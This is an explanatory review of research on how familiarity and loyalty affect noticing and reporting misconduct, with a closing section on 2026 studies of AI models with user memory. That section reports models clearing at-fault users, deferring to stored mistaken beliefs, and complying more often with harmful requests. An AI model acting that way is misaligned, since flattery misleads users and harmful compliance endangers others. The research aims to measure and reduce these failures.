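Reeck and Ariely (2025), in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions*, report six experiments in which repeated cheating could turn into constant cheating. Ariely obtained one of the two disputed data sets in the retracted paper on signing forms, so these results are best treated as tentative until another laboratory replicates them. In *Moral Rationalization Contributes More Strongly to Escalation of Unethical Behavior*, excusing a first misdeed led to further ones mainly among people for whom being moral is less central to their sense of self.

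Participants in these experiments were deciding whether to do wrong themselves, so the results can't replace the penny-jar experiments as evidence about observers. A player who bribes an official expects to win a contract, whereas the clerk gains nothing from the finance director's invoices. The bribery results are still relevant to her, because if serious misconduct often arrives in a single leap, she has a good chance of noticing it even if her only baseline is the director's recent conduct. That baseline fails mainly when conduct worsens slowly, and the experiments give conflicting results on how common that is.

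### Lucky escapes

Normalization also depends on nothing bad having happened yet. NASA's managers were reassured by each shuttle that returned safely despite a damaged seal. In experiments on near misses, the management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that people tend to treat a lucky escape as evidence of safety.

People can read too much into luck even when they know that outcomes are random. In *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events*, participants guessed the results of five coin tosses and then chose a bet on the next five. The safest bet paid 25 cents regardless of how many guesses were correct. The reward doubled with each correct guess that a bet required, up to $8 for all five.

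Because the tosses are random, anyone can work out what each bet is worth. The chance of at least three correct guesses is one half, so the $2 bet on three is worth $1 on average. The $4 bet on four is worth 75 cents, and the $8 bet on all five is worth 25 cents, no more than the safest option. A lucky start doesn't change these figures, but people who had guessed well at first chose riskier bets, including in an experiment with a real coin.

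Organizations may reinforce the habit by rewarding whoever was lucky. *Bold or reckless* asked people to compare an employee whose risk had paid off with one who had avoided the risk. Respondents put the risk-taker's chance of being the one promoted at 79%, where 50% meant equal chances. A company that works this way will gradually fill its senior posts with people whose experience has led them to expect risks to pay off.

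Near misses can also frighten people. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter*, a survey of agricultural students in Ireland, found that 106 of them, about a quarter, had had a close call on a farm in the past year. Between 78% and 91% of this group, depending on the hazard, rated the risk as high. Students on dangerous farms probably have more close calls and better reasons to worry, so the close calls may not have caused their concern. But a student who jumps clear of a tractor feels the danger at the time, unlike an engineer who finds soot in a booster after a safe landing.

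These studies concern physical and financial risk. The experiment that comes closest to testing how people judge misconduct is in a 2010 paper by Gino, Lisa Shu and Bazerman, which reported that observers judge the ethics of a decision by its outcome, even when the outcome was due to chance. If that were right, a clerk would think worse of an improper payment that happened to ruin a supplier than of an identical one that did no harm. But *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* did not confirm the result in its main planned analysis. Bazerman has withdrawn his support for the 2010 paper too, in a second statement on Many Co-Authors.

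There is reasonable evidence that people become comfortable with a danger that has not yet hurt them, but we can still only guess whether they become comfortable with a colleague's dishonesty in the same way.

### Reading about the same wrongdoing again

Familiarity is easier to test, because researchers only have to show people the same act more than once. In laboratory experiments published in 2022, the psychologist Daniel Effron found that people judged a wrongdoing less harshly if they had already read about it. He called this the moral repetition effect. In two of the experiments, which used headlines about corporate misconduct, people rated acts they had already read about as 3 points less unethical on a 100-point scale.

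In those experiments, the readings were only minutes apart and participants had little else to think about, so the effect might have vanished by the next day. For *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, Pillai, Fazio and Effron tested this by sending headlines to people's phones during their daily lives. They published their predictions and planned analysis in advance, and their data are public.

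The 607 American adults who completed the study received five text messages a day for 15 days. The messages included eight invented headlines about corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. Participants rated how interesting each headline was, which gave them a reason to read it. On day 16 they rated how unethical, unusual and true the eight familiar headlines and eight new ones seemed, and how angry each one made them. The researchers rotated which headlines were familiar across groups, so the familiar ones were not milder overall than the new ones.

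People rated new wrongdoings 80.9 on average for how unethical they were, and familiar ones 79.4. In the main statistical model the difference was 1.43 points, or 0.12 standard deviations of the differences between each person's two sets of ratings. If those differences follow a bell curve, about 55% of people judged the familiar acts more leniently and 45% more harshly. The effect is real, but it could not be detected in any one person. In the two laboratory experiments, it was 0.25 standard deviations.

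More repetitions had a larger effect, though each one added less than the last. Participants saw the familiar headlines 2, 4, 8 or 16 times, counting the final survey. The researchers estimated that each doubling lowered the rating by about 0.55 points, so going from 8 to 16 views had the same effect as going from 1 to 2. An earlier experiment by Effron found a drop after the first repetition but no clear change between 2 and 6 views. Among Florida's restaurant inspectors, nearly all of the decline in reported violations also came between the first and second visits.

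If the curve continued well beyond 16 views, someone who encountered the same wrongdoing every month for ten years would rate it only about 4 points lower than a newcomer would, with about half of that drop coming in the first year. This is a rough extrapolation, but it suggests that ten years of exposure would not make a theft seem acceptable.

Fading anger appears to explain most of the effect. Participants felt less angry about the familiar acts, and the less angry they were, the less unethical they judged the acts. This accounted for 0.97 of the 1.43 points. Another 0.25 points came from the familiar acts seeming less unusual. This resembles normalization on a small scale, since people who have read about something several times may start to think it is common and therefore not so bad. Earlier experiments gave mixed results on this second explanation. Both explanations rest on statistical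 links between ratings from the same survey, so they cannot prove what caused the milder judgments.

Repetition also made the headlines seem more believable. The average truth rating rose from 47 for new headlines to 51 for familiar ones, although all of them were false. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. A clerk who has heard for years that the director pads his invoices may be more convinced of it than a newcomer but less bothered by it, which complicates the usual picture of the long-serving insider who cannot believe that anything is wrong. This combination would fit the accounting frauds in which employees knew and said nothing, though fear of losing their jobs explains their silence at least as well.

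Reading these headlines differs considerably from seeing misconduct in an accounts office. The researchers replaced company names with descriptions such as "beverage company", and participants had no relationship with any of the companies. They read the same sentence repeatedly, whereas a veteran sees different acts by one person. Pillai and colleagues expect the effect to carry over to different descriptions of the same act but have not tested this. The wrongdoings were also severe, so the study shows little about how repetition affects a borderline case, where a slightly weaker reaction might determine whether the clerk reports it.

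Even so, familiarity has the soundest laboratory support of the mechanisms tested here, at least in the sense that people react less strongly to misconduct they have encountered before. Several experiments have found this effect, under increasingly realistic conditions, but it is small. No comparable experiment supports the idea that observers accept a principal's dishonesty because it grew gradually. A better test than the penny jars would give people a written rule and show them violations of it directly, so that nobody could confuse a lowered standard with a bad guess. Some participants would watch the violations grow over several weeks, and others would see only the last one.

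## Closeness, loyalty and the decision to report

The people who read headlines about unnamed companies had no reason to protect anyone, but a clerk who has worked with the finance director for ten years may have several. She may be unable to believe that he would steal, in which case better evidence might persuade her. If she already believes it and is keeping quiet, the company needs to give her a reason to speak or protect her if she does.

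Researchers have mostly studied noticing misconduct and reporting it separately. Communication scholars have tested whether people can tell when someone close to them is lying, and psychologists and management scholars have asked whether people would report a friend.

### Confidence and accuracy

In 1986 the communication researchers Steven McCornack and Malcolm Parks proposed that people become worse at spotting a partner's lies as the relationship develops. They argued that partners grow more confident that they can spot each other's lies, and that this confidence makes them readier to assume that what they hear is true. The results of their study of dating couples fitted this explanation.

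The assumption of honesty is hard to shake. Timothy Levine, who later worked with McCornack, recalls an early experiment that made some participants suspicious. Even the most suspicious group leaned toward believing what they heard. Levine at first put this down to lazy thinking, but he came to see it as "functional, adaptive, and conducive to correct inference". His truth-default theory holds that people believe others until something gives them a reason to stop.

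Believing people by default usually works, as an example with invented numbers shows. If a colleague tells the truth in 95 of every 100 statements, someone who believes all of them is right 95 times. A more suspicious listener, who catches half of the lies but also doubts a fifth of the true statements, is right only about 79 times. If the colleague lies half the time, however, the trusting listener is right 50 times in 100 and the suspicious one 65 times. Trust is therefore a good policy toward most finance directors, but a clerk who trusts hers won't easily find out if he or she is one of the few who steal.

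Some evidence suggests that closeness can help people detect lies. In one study in *Examinations of the Deception Attribution Process of Friends and Intimates*, from Purdue University, intimate partners were generally more accurate than friends at detecting lies about both facts and feelings. Wives judged their husbands more accurately than husbands judged their wives. Accuracy was not significantly related to how good the partners thought their marriage was, which suggests that affection itself neither helped nor hurt much.

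People may also have little incentive to find out whether their trust is accurate. Le et al. (2025), in *Expressed and perceived honesty benefits relationships even when couples are not accurate*, studied romantic partners who asked each other to change something, a conversation in which honesty is risky. Couples benefited from believing that a partner was honest, whether or not they were right. If the same holds at work, the clerk and the director will get along better as long as she believes he is honest, and nothing in their daily dealings will show her if she is wrong.

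Long acquaintance does improve judgments of personality. In 1988 the psychologists David Funder and Randall Colvin compared descriptions of people's personalities by their acquaintances with descriptions by strangers who had watched them on video for about five minutes. The acquaintances' descriptions matched people's descriptions of themselves much more closely. In an accounts office, a clerk who knows that the director is disorganized has reason to think that a missing purchase order is an innocent mistake.

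But agreement with a person's own description is a poor test of whether others would notice he was a thief. A dishonest director will probably describe himself as honest, and friends who believe him will agree. Both strangers and acquaintances also agree better about visible traits, such as talkativeness, than about hidden ones, and embezzlers work hard to hide their dishonesty. So the clerk may well know the director's character better than a newcomer does and still be no better at telling whether this invoice is false.

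### Protecting someone close

In experiments on reporting, researchers usually tell participants that the person did something wrong, so participants don't have to decide whether to believe it. *Punish or Protect* (Weidman, Sowden and colleagues, 2019) reports ten studies with 2,847 participants. People consistently expected to protect someone close to them who had done wrong, especially when the wrong was severe.

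A company would hope for the opposite, since it most needs to hear about the severe cases. But the pattern makes some sense, because a friend who has committed a serious offense has more to lose from being reported. Participants were less protective when the researchers encouraged them to think about the situation in the third person, as if it were happening to someone else. Warren, who edits the British Psychological Society's research digest, points out that participants were only predicting what they would do. Weidman and colleagues suspect that people may underestimate how willing they would be to lie to the police for someone they love.

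Severity may not always have this effect. Neuroscience News' *We Are More Forgiving When People Close to Us Misbehave* quotes a researcher named Forbes, whose work did not cover extremely immoral acts. She expected such acts to strain a relationship more, which might reduce the wish to protect the offender.

People who shield a friend from the authorities may still object to what the friend did. *The Relational Nature of Punishment* (2026) reports five preregistered experiments with 2,170 participants. Participants wanted less official punishment for someone close to them than for someone distant, but they were more likely to confront the close person directly and to punish that person themselves. A clerk who behaved like this might privately tell the director to stop. That could end a minor abuse quickly, but it would also warn a determined thief to cover his tracks, and the company would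 have no record of her objection.

### Fairness against loyalty

A potential whistleblower often has to choose between holding everyone to the same standard and standing by her own people. In five online studies, Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013) tested whether the weight people give to each value affects their willingness to report (*The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*).

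In the first study, 83 people rated how likely they would be, on a scale from 1 to 7, to report each of seven offenses, from taking $1 from a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. The average rating fell from 5.32 when the offender was a stranger to 5.02 for an acquaintance, 4.48 for "a close friend you've known for years" and 4.27 for a close family member. Those who valued fairness over loyalty were more willing to report overall, though the correlation was modest (0.28).

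The next study tried to change people's priorities. The researchers asked 142 participants to write short essays on why justice matters more than loyalty, or the reverse, before they rated the same offenses. The essays made little difference to how people treated strangers and a larger difference to how they treated friends and relatives:

| Person who did wrong | Willingness to report after a fairness essay | Willingness to report after a loyalty essay | Difference |
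|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 5.48 | 5.37 | 0.11 |
| Acquaintance | 5.33 | 4.99 | 0.34 |
| Close friend | 4.65 | 3.96 | 0.69 |
| Family member | 4.44 | 3.56 | 0.88 |

Across all four, the difference was 0.47 standard deviations. Someone who has just written an essay praising loyalty may guess what the researchers want to hear, so they repeated the experiment with 151 people, presenting the essay and the ratings as two separate studies. The effect shrank to 0.36 standard deviations, and only three participants said they were suspicious.

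Another 135 people recalled a real occasion when someone they knew had done something morally wrong and they could have reported it. Half were asked for a time when they reported it and half for a time when they did not. Independent readers judged that fairness had played a part in 72% of the decisions to report and 5% of the decisions to stay silent. Loyalty had played a part in 23% of the decisions to report and 49% of the decisions to stay silent.

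These recollections are the paper's clearest evidence that loyalty can stop people from acting without changing what they believe, because everyone who kept silent described the act as wrong. But the instructions guaranteed that they would, since anyone whose loyalty had persuaded them that nothing wrong had happened would have had no wrongdoing to recall.

In the last study, 157 people saw shoddy work that they thought another online worker had submitted. Their answers about that worker were 0.37 standard deviations less favorable after an essay on fairness among fellow workers than after one on loyalty. Waytz and colleagues averaged the answers to two questions. The first was whether to block the worker from future studies, a decision that appeared to affect the worker's income. The second was whether the worker had broken any rules, which is a question about belief. The essay on loyalty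 could therefore have made participants more reluctant to punish a violation or less inclined to see one, and the average doesn't show which.

### Friends, peers and superiors

In *Psychological and Hierarchical Closeness as Opposing Factors in Whistleblowing*, Batolas, Perkovic and Mitkidis (2022) combined 22 such experiments with 4,316 participants. They wanted to explain a puzzling result from an earlier analysis, *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005), which found that people were more inclined to report those who were closer to them.

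Batolas and colleagues suspected that "closeness" had covered two different things. Psychological closeness, such as friendship or liking, reduced people's willingness to report by 0.46 standard deviations. If willingness follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen participant judging a more distant colleague would be more willing to report than one judging a close colleague about 63% of the time. Hierarchical closeness, which means that the wrongdoer is a peer and not a superior, raised willingness by 0.34 standard deviations.

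The effect of friendship varied considerably between experiments. It was weaker than average, at 0.29, in a study of professional auditors. They read a scenario in which their manager, presented as either likeable or not, was considering a job offer from a client, which could compromise the audit. The effect may have been weaker because of the auditors' training and professional duty, or because even the likeable manager was a stranger rather than a friend.

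The ten-year clerk faces both problems, because she likes the finance director and he is her superior. If she stays silent, an observer might call it loyalty when she is mostly wary of accusing a powerful man.

### Wrongdoing for the company's benefit

Employees can also do wrong to help their organization, which the management scholars Elizabeth Umphress and John Bingham called unethical pro-organizational behavior. Examples include misleading the public to make an employer look good and keeping a customer's overpayment.

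With Marie Mitchell, they surveyed working people in 2010 and found that those who identified strongly with their employer were more willing to do such things, but only if they also believed strongly in returning favors. A long career gives an employee more favors to repay.

Whether loyalty gives an employee a reason to report misconduct depends on who benefits from it. If the director's invoices hide money he is taking for himself, an employee loyal to him has a reason to stay silent, while one loyal to the company has a reason to report. If they hide a bribe that won the company its largest contract, both employees have a reason to stay silent. A survey question about "loyalty" that doesn't distinguish these cases will group people whose loyalty is a reason to report with people whose loyalty is a reason to stay silent.

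van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) make a similar criticism of the idea that whistleblowers simply trade loyalty for fairness. They argue that whistleblowers also choose between loyalties, and that a workplace can make reporting easier by drawing attention to the larger groups to which its employees belong. Waytz and colleagues had suggested much the same in 2013, when they proposed presenting whistleblowing as loyalty to society as a whole.

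### Federal employees who saw wrongdoing

Workplace surveys lack the control of an experiment, but they cover decisions people actually made. Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019), in *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*, analyzed a 2010 survey of 42,020 US federal employees. About one in ten had personally seen or obtained direct evidence of illegal or wasteful activity in the past year. Most of it was waste, and 35% of the cases cost more than $100,000.

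Of the witnesses the researchers could classify, 1,764 had told someone with authority and 1,312 had told nobody. Most of the rest had told only friends, relatives or coworkers. About 80% of those who reported had done so only inside their own agency.

Dungan and colleagues compared 14 possible influences on the decision to report misconduct. Concern for people outside one's own group was most strongly associated with reporting. Each extra point on a five-point scale of that concern multiplied the odds of reporting by 1.32, while each extra point on a four-point scale of concern about loyalty multiplied them by 0.88. The loyalty effect is small. If an employee at the bottom of the loyalty scale had a 60% chance of reporting, an otherwise identical colleague at the top would have a 51% chance.

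Even this modest effect is uncertain, because it was not statistically significant by the usual standard once the researchers accounted for how often the wrongdoing occurred and how much it cost. The loyalty questions also covered more than affection. One was about the fear of damaging relationships with coworkers, and another was about the fear of being "seen as disloyal", which an employee could have without feeling any loyalty. People also answered after deciding whether to report, so those who had kept quiet may have cited loyalty to justify their silence.

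To reduce that last problem, Dungan and colleagues asked 150 online workers about their values before revealing that the study concerned whistleblowing. Of the 14 factors, only loyalty and concern for others significantly predicted willingness to report, though the participants themselves rated fear of reprisals and the organization's fairness as far more important. But the answers concerned imagined misconduct, and in the federal survey loyalty was a better predictor of what people said they would do than of what they had done.

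Bergemann and Aven (2023), in *Whistleblowing and Group Affiliation*, used the same federal survey to study whom people protect. Among 2,901 employees who knew of wrongdoing by another government employee, they compared those in workgroups with a strong spirit of teamwork to those in workgroups without one. People in close-knit groups were less likely to report one of their own but more likely to report an outsider. Bergemann and Aven attribute this to members expecting their colleagues to back them up against retaliation. They found the same pattern in answers about hypothetical wrongdoing and in a separate experiment.

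The clerk's years in the office can therefore make her either less or more likely to report misconduct. A friendly office makes her less likely to report the finance director if she thinks of him as part of her team. But if he works two floors up and her friends are the other clerks, their support could give her the courage to report him.

### Loyalty as a reason to speak

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic argument that loyalty can lead people to speak up. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), he wrote that members of a declining organization can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives them more reason to try to fix what is wrong. On this view, a clerk who cares about the company will report the invoices because she wants it to survive, while an indifferent clerk will look for another job.

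Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran applied this reasoning to length of service, suggesting that older, senior employees with long tenure are more likely to have "the commitment and power to employ voice" (quoted in *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media*). Their analysis combined 193 correlations from 26 samples totaling 18,781 people. Bergemann and Aven cite it as evidence that longer-serving employees tend to report more.

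Stansbury and Victor (2009), in *Whistle-Blowing Among Young Employees*, found a similar difference in a survey of 1,417 American workers, of whom 314 had seen misconduct. Young employees with short tenure were substantially less likely to report what they had seen. They also felt less informal pressure from those around them to behave well, but this mostly did not explain the gap. Age may matter as much as tenure. In a survey of 2,121 British workers described in GPA's *[UK] Gen Z less likely to be workplace whistleblowers* (2025), 56% of those aged 18 to 24 said they would report a risk to someone's health or safety, compared with 77% of those aged 35 to 44 and 86% of the oldest group. Older workers usually have longer tenure, but they also have more savings, more senior jobs and perhaps more confidence.

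Other studies have found no significant relationship between tenure and reporting. Vadera, Aguilera and Caza list five in *Making Sense of Whistle-Blowing's Antecedents*, and Dungan and colleagues found that adding years of employment, education and supervisory status did not significantly improve their predictions. Vadera and colleagues conclude that where tenure does matter, long-serving employees are more likely to report inside the organization and less likely to go outside it. They know whom to tell and have earned some standing with their superiors. Newcomers may lack that knowledge and standing, so those who do speak up are more likely to go to outsiders, as the two young employees at Theranos did.

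Loyalty may encourage reporting, as Hirschman argued, but only up to a point. Vadera and colleagues describe a survey of 613 management accountants in which those moderately committed to their organization were the most willing to report wrongdoing. The least committed may not have cared enough to report it, and the most committed may have put the organization's reputation first. In support of Hirschman, one experiment found that reminding people of their loyalty to a group made them more willing to report misconduct. But Francesca Gino was one of its three authors, so the finding needs independent replication before it can be treated as strong evidence.

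This evidence concerns loyalty to an organization and years of service to it. The federal survey recorded how long people had worked for the government, not how long they had known the wrongdoer, and a civil servant of 20 years may have met her supervisor only recently. The studies of tenure therefore can't show whether knowing a particular principal for a long time makes people protect him. The experiments on friendship suggest that it could, if acquaintance turns into affection.

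### What self-reports leave out

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people's own accounts of what they did or would do, which are probably too flattering. Dungan and colleagues cite an experiment in which only 9.4% of people blew the whistle when they had a real opportunity, and note that people generally overstate their willingness. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran found that most predictors of whistleblowing were more strongly linked to intentions than to actions. Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, objects that scholars have repeated this concern about intentions for decades with little new evidence. Still, intentions are a poor guide to how many people will report, even if they indicate fairly well who is likelier to.

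Surveys of current employees also miss anyone who has left. If whistleblowers often lose their jobs, as many of those who exposed large corporate frauds said they had, few will stay long enough to be surveyed as ten-year veterans. A larger share of the remaining veterans will be people who kept quiet, so comparing them with newcomers will make long service seem to discourage reporting more than it does.

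An opposite bias arises because people can report only what they recognize as wrong. Bergemann and Aven acknowledge that relationships at work may affect whether someone sees an act as wrongdoing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 veterans and 100 newcomers all handle the same fraudulent invoices. Forty veterans recognize that something is wrong, and 28 of them report it. Eighty newcomers recognize it, and 40 report it. A survey limited to people who recognized wrongdoing would find that 70% of veterans reported it, compared with 50% of newcomers. Long service would seem to encourage people to speak up, even though the veterans made 12 fewer reports than the newcomers.

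## Experiments on AI models that remember their user

In 2026, several groups tested AI models by asking the same question with and without information about the user and checking whether the answers differed consistently. In nearly all of these tests, the user is the model's principal, and the researchers want to know whether the model will side with a user who is wrong.

### Telling users they were at fault

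Jain and colleagues collected the most realistic histories. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used the researchers' chatbot for whatever they would normally ask an AI, averaging about 90 questions each. The researchers then put ten personal dilemmas to five models as if each student were asking. The dilemmas came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers judge who was in the wrong. In all ten, the strangers had blamed the person asking. Each dilemma ended with some version of "Was I wrong?" A response counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user was at fault.

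The models responded with no context, with a student's full conversations, or with a memory profile, which is a model's summary of the student based on those conversations. The table shows how often each model cleared the user without context and how many percentage points each kind of context added.

| Model | No context | Full conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 30% | +12 | +45 |
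| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini (OpenAI) | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 (OpenAI) | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

By these estimates, Gemini 2.5 Pro clears the user about 75% of the time with a memory profile, up from 30% without one. It is less clear that acquaintance causes the increase. The profile contains only what a model found in the conversations, yet in three of the five models it had a much larger effect than the conversations did. The profile came with an instruction to personalize the response, and Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions may matter more than the information.

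The researchers also tried conversations of the same length that had nothing to do with the student. These alone added 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. The researchers measured how well two of the models understood the student's personality, and better understanding made no significant difference. Loyalty between people tends to grow as they get to know each other, so this effect resembles loyalty only on the surface.

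In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) found a similar drop in older models. They wrote 100 questions in which a user makes an exaggerated moral claim that invites agreement, and scored the responses from 0 (complete agreement) to 100 (complete resistance). GPT-4o-mini scored 83 without memory and between 43 and 51 with it, depending on the memory system. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B fell from 94 to between 50 and 60. The researchers also examined attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input when computing a response. Per token, stored memories received more than twice as much attention as the user's question, though attention is only a rough guide to what determines a response.

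### A gentler tone or a different verdict

A model could be kinder to a user it knows and still reach the same verdict. Kelley and Riedl (2026) measured tone and substance separately in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*. They gave nine models 250 posts from the same Reddit forum, all by people the forum had blamed. For half of the responses, the model was also given a persona, an invented description of the user's age, job, education and personality. Another model then compared responses written with and without a persona in pairs, so a result of 50% means the persona made no difference.

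The persona made the response more emotionally supportive in 64% of pairs and more hedged in 68%. For blame, the figure was 50.3%, and none of the nine models showed a significant change. These users got the same verdict in softer language. Kelley and Riedl point out that real users may not notice that the verdict is the same, because a very sympathetic response can sound like agreement.

Outside moral judgment, the effect depended on the model's role. When people asked for open-ended advice, the model with a persona usually challenged the user more, and it was more accepting of the user's account of the problem in only 27% of pairs. In debates, where the model and the user were equals, a persona made the model more open to the user's position in 70% of pairs. Kelley and Riedl think that a model acting as an adviser uses personal details to diagnose the problem, while one acting as a peer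 uses them to avoid conflict.

They also ran ten-round debates with a single model, Qwen3-235B. Telling the model its opponent's persona did not significantly change how often it gave up its position. It gave in more often when the opponent argued from supposed personal experience, as a finance director would by saying "I've done it this way for twenty years."

Jain and colleagues found that a memory profile changed the verdict, whereas Kelley and Riedl found that a persona changed only the tone. A persona is a weaker test of memory because it records nothing the user has said or done. Kelley and Riedl also didn't tell the models how to use the persona. If the instruction to personalize caused most of the change in the verdict, the two results are compatible, and developers could fix much of the problem by rewriting that one paragraph.

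### Opinions that return as facts

A user's remark can also affect a model's judgment long after the conversation has ended. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models a list of 4 to 16 memories about a user, followed by a neutral question that touched on one of the user's beliefs. The median model failed on 97% of the questions by deferring to the stored belief, and the best, GPT-5.2, failed on 59%.

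These numbers measure worst-case performance rather than how often models fail in ordinary use. The researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that would make models fail, and they counted an item as failed if any one of three attempts went wrong. A model that gave in half the time would fail 87.5% of the items, assuming independent attempts. Memory was still part of the cause, since failures fell substantially when Pulipaka and colleagues removed it. Models deferred almost as readily to a user's claimed expertise (92%) as to the user's self-image (95%). Neither larger models nor models that reason at length before responding did consistently better.

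A model could be good at using memory and still misuse it. Gemini 3 Pro failed only 4% of the questions that required it to use a relevant memory, but it failed all the sycophancy questions.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, compared a conversation with the notes that a memory system makes of it. They wrote short chats in which a user voices a mistaken belief to an assistant, then asked five models a related question. Some questions were about science and medicine. Another 200 were two-option moral dilemmas on which people broadly agree, and in those chats the user voiced a norm that would excuse the worse option. The researchers counted how many of the answers that a model got right without any history switched to the one the user's belief favored.

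On the moral dilemmas, GPT-5.2 switched 1% of its correct answers when the researchers simply asked again, and 6% when it had the whole chat. When commercial memory systems replaced the chat, it switched 18% with Zep, 34% with MemOS and 41% with Mem0. Its accuracy with Mem0 was 56%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 2% with the full chat to 40% with Mem0, and Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, reached 70%. The effect was far smaller on science and medicine, where GPT-5.2 never switched more than 4% of its correct answers.

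GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rate in *PersistBench*, so a good score on one of these tests does not guarantee a good score on another. A model may be more easily swayed by the user's view on moral questions than on scientific ones because it has less to check that view against.

The moral result looks more like normalization than loyalty. Suppose the director once told the company's AI assistant that purchase orders are a formality. If the assistant saves that remark as a fact about how the company works, its baseline for normal conduct shifts immediately, on the director's word alone.

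### Whose words survive

Bensal and colleagues traced much of the damage to extraction, the step in which a memory system picks out short statements to keep. The systems took these mostly from what the user had said and dropped the assistant's objections. The wording of the prompt that presented the memories to the model also contributed.

To test what the memory systems retained, the researchers had the assistant support the user's mistaken norm in some chats and argue against it in others. With Mem0, the model later switched 44% of its moral answers after a supportive chat and 42% after a critical one. Critical chats lowered the rate more with MemOS, from 44% to 31%, and with Zep, from 25% to 16%. Only Zep clearly retained the assistant's stance on both scientific and moral questions.

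But when the user conceded the point, the rate fell to between 6% and 7% with all three systems. Correct beliefs carried over too. When the user had been right and the model wrong, Mem0 and MemOS led the model to the right moral answer about 87% of the time. That figure is based on few questions, because models rarely got the moral dilemmas wrong to begin with (GPT-5.2 missed about one in twenty).

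These systems therefore preserve the user's final position more reliably than anyone else's. An honest user who admits a mistake corrects the record, but if a dishonest director never concedes anything, the record will look as if nobody objected, even if the assistant questioned every invoice at the time.

Some AI agents write their own notes, which gives them a chance to leave out a doubtful claim. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, tested sixteen models of different generations on 1,600 tasks. In each task, a user made a claim in one chat, and the agent then answered a related question in a new session, with only its own notes from the first. When the agent had saved the claim, its later answers relied on it 68% of the time, compared with 36% when it had not. In 39% of runs, the note stated the claim more authoritatively than the user had.

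The comparison between saved and unsaved claims is imperfect because an agent may be more likely to save a claim it already finds plausible, and it would have got those questions wrong anyway. But when the researchers firmly instructed agents not to save such claims, failures fell back to the level of runs with nothing saved, which is good evidence that the notes themselves do harm. Later models failed less often overall, though a saved note still more than doubled their failure rate.

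Keeping the full conversation nearly solved the problem for Bensal and colleagues, but it did not in *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). On factual questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 74% of the time without memory. Its accuracy was between 56% and 63% with seven different memory systems, and 62% with the full dialogue, no better than with the best of those systems. In a separate analysis of a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, about three fifths of the errors with three leading memory systems came after the system had retrieved the relevant memory. Better retrieval alone therefore won't help much, because the model also has to recognize that a user's recollection is not evidence.

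*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* also reports that user profiles and retrieved memories consistently increased sycophancy across 13 models.

### Attempts to correct the problem

The simplest remedy is a warning. Bensal and colleagues warned GPT-5.2 that its memories might be opinions or misconceptions and told it to judge as a neutral third party. With Mem0, the share of moral answers that switched fell from 41% to 27%.

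Changing what the system stored worked better. When the researchers got Mem0 to take in the assistant's side of the conversation, the rate fell to 20%. They did this by labeling everything as the user's words, so Mem0 often recorded the assistant's objection as the user's belief. Replacing the extracted statements with a prose summary that tracked who said what cut the rate to 13% and slightly improved the model's recall of ordinary facts. Bensal and colleagues don't recommend summaries as a finished product, because their version couldn't reconcile new information with old and would probably get worse over a long history.

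Mao and colleagues also found that editing a stored note worked better than correcting the agent in conversation, but the gains were modest. Failures on related questions fell from 36% to 30% in one of their two agent systems and from 38% to 32% in the other.

Another approach is to show the model fewer memories. Pulipaka and colleagues filtered them by how closely their wording resembled the question. As they tightened the filter, sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14%, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%, so the strictest filter was nearly the same as having no memory. When a second model chose the relevant memories instead, sycophancy hardly changed, probably because the user's mistaken belief is often highly relevant to the question.

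When Xiang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash "Are you sure?", its average accuracy fell by between 10 and 28 points, depending on the memory system. They conclude that the question reinforced answers that memory had already distorted. The drop may have another explanation. Earlier work cited by Jain and colleagues found that models often abandon correct answers when asked this, with or without memory. A model may take the question as a hint that the user is unhappy.

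A reminder to use memory only where appropriate helped when a memory conflicted with evidence, raising accuracy on those questions by 32 points with the full dialogue. But it also made the model 13 to 21 points worse at personal recommendations, where it was supposed to use its memory. A company could accept that loss more easily in an assistant that reviews invoices than in one that recommends restaurants.

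### Harmless memories and harmful requests

The users in these tests mostly held mistaken beliefs, but *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies users who ask for something harmful. It finds that true, innocent memories about a user can make a model more willing to help, because the model uses them to interpret the request as innocent. The paper calls this intent legitimation. In its example, the agent remembers that a user named Audrey likes hiking, so it treats a malicious request as a question about campfires and gives detailed instructions.

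Their test, PS-Bench, uses ten invented people with long histories of everyday conversation about work, hobbies and plans. Nothing in the histories is harmful, and nobody has tampered with them. The researchers gave five models the same harmful requests with and without memory. The requests fell into eight categories, including financial crime, self-harm, abuse and invasion of privacy. Five memory systems each supplied three memories per request. Without memory, the models received the same general instructions but no information about the user.

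| Model | Harmful compliance without memory | With memory, across five systems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5% to 29.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8% to 29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9% to 24.9% |
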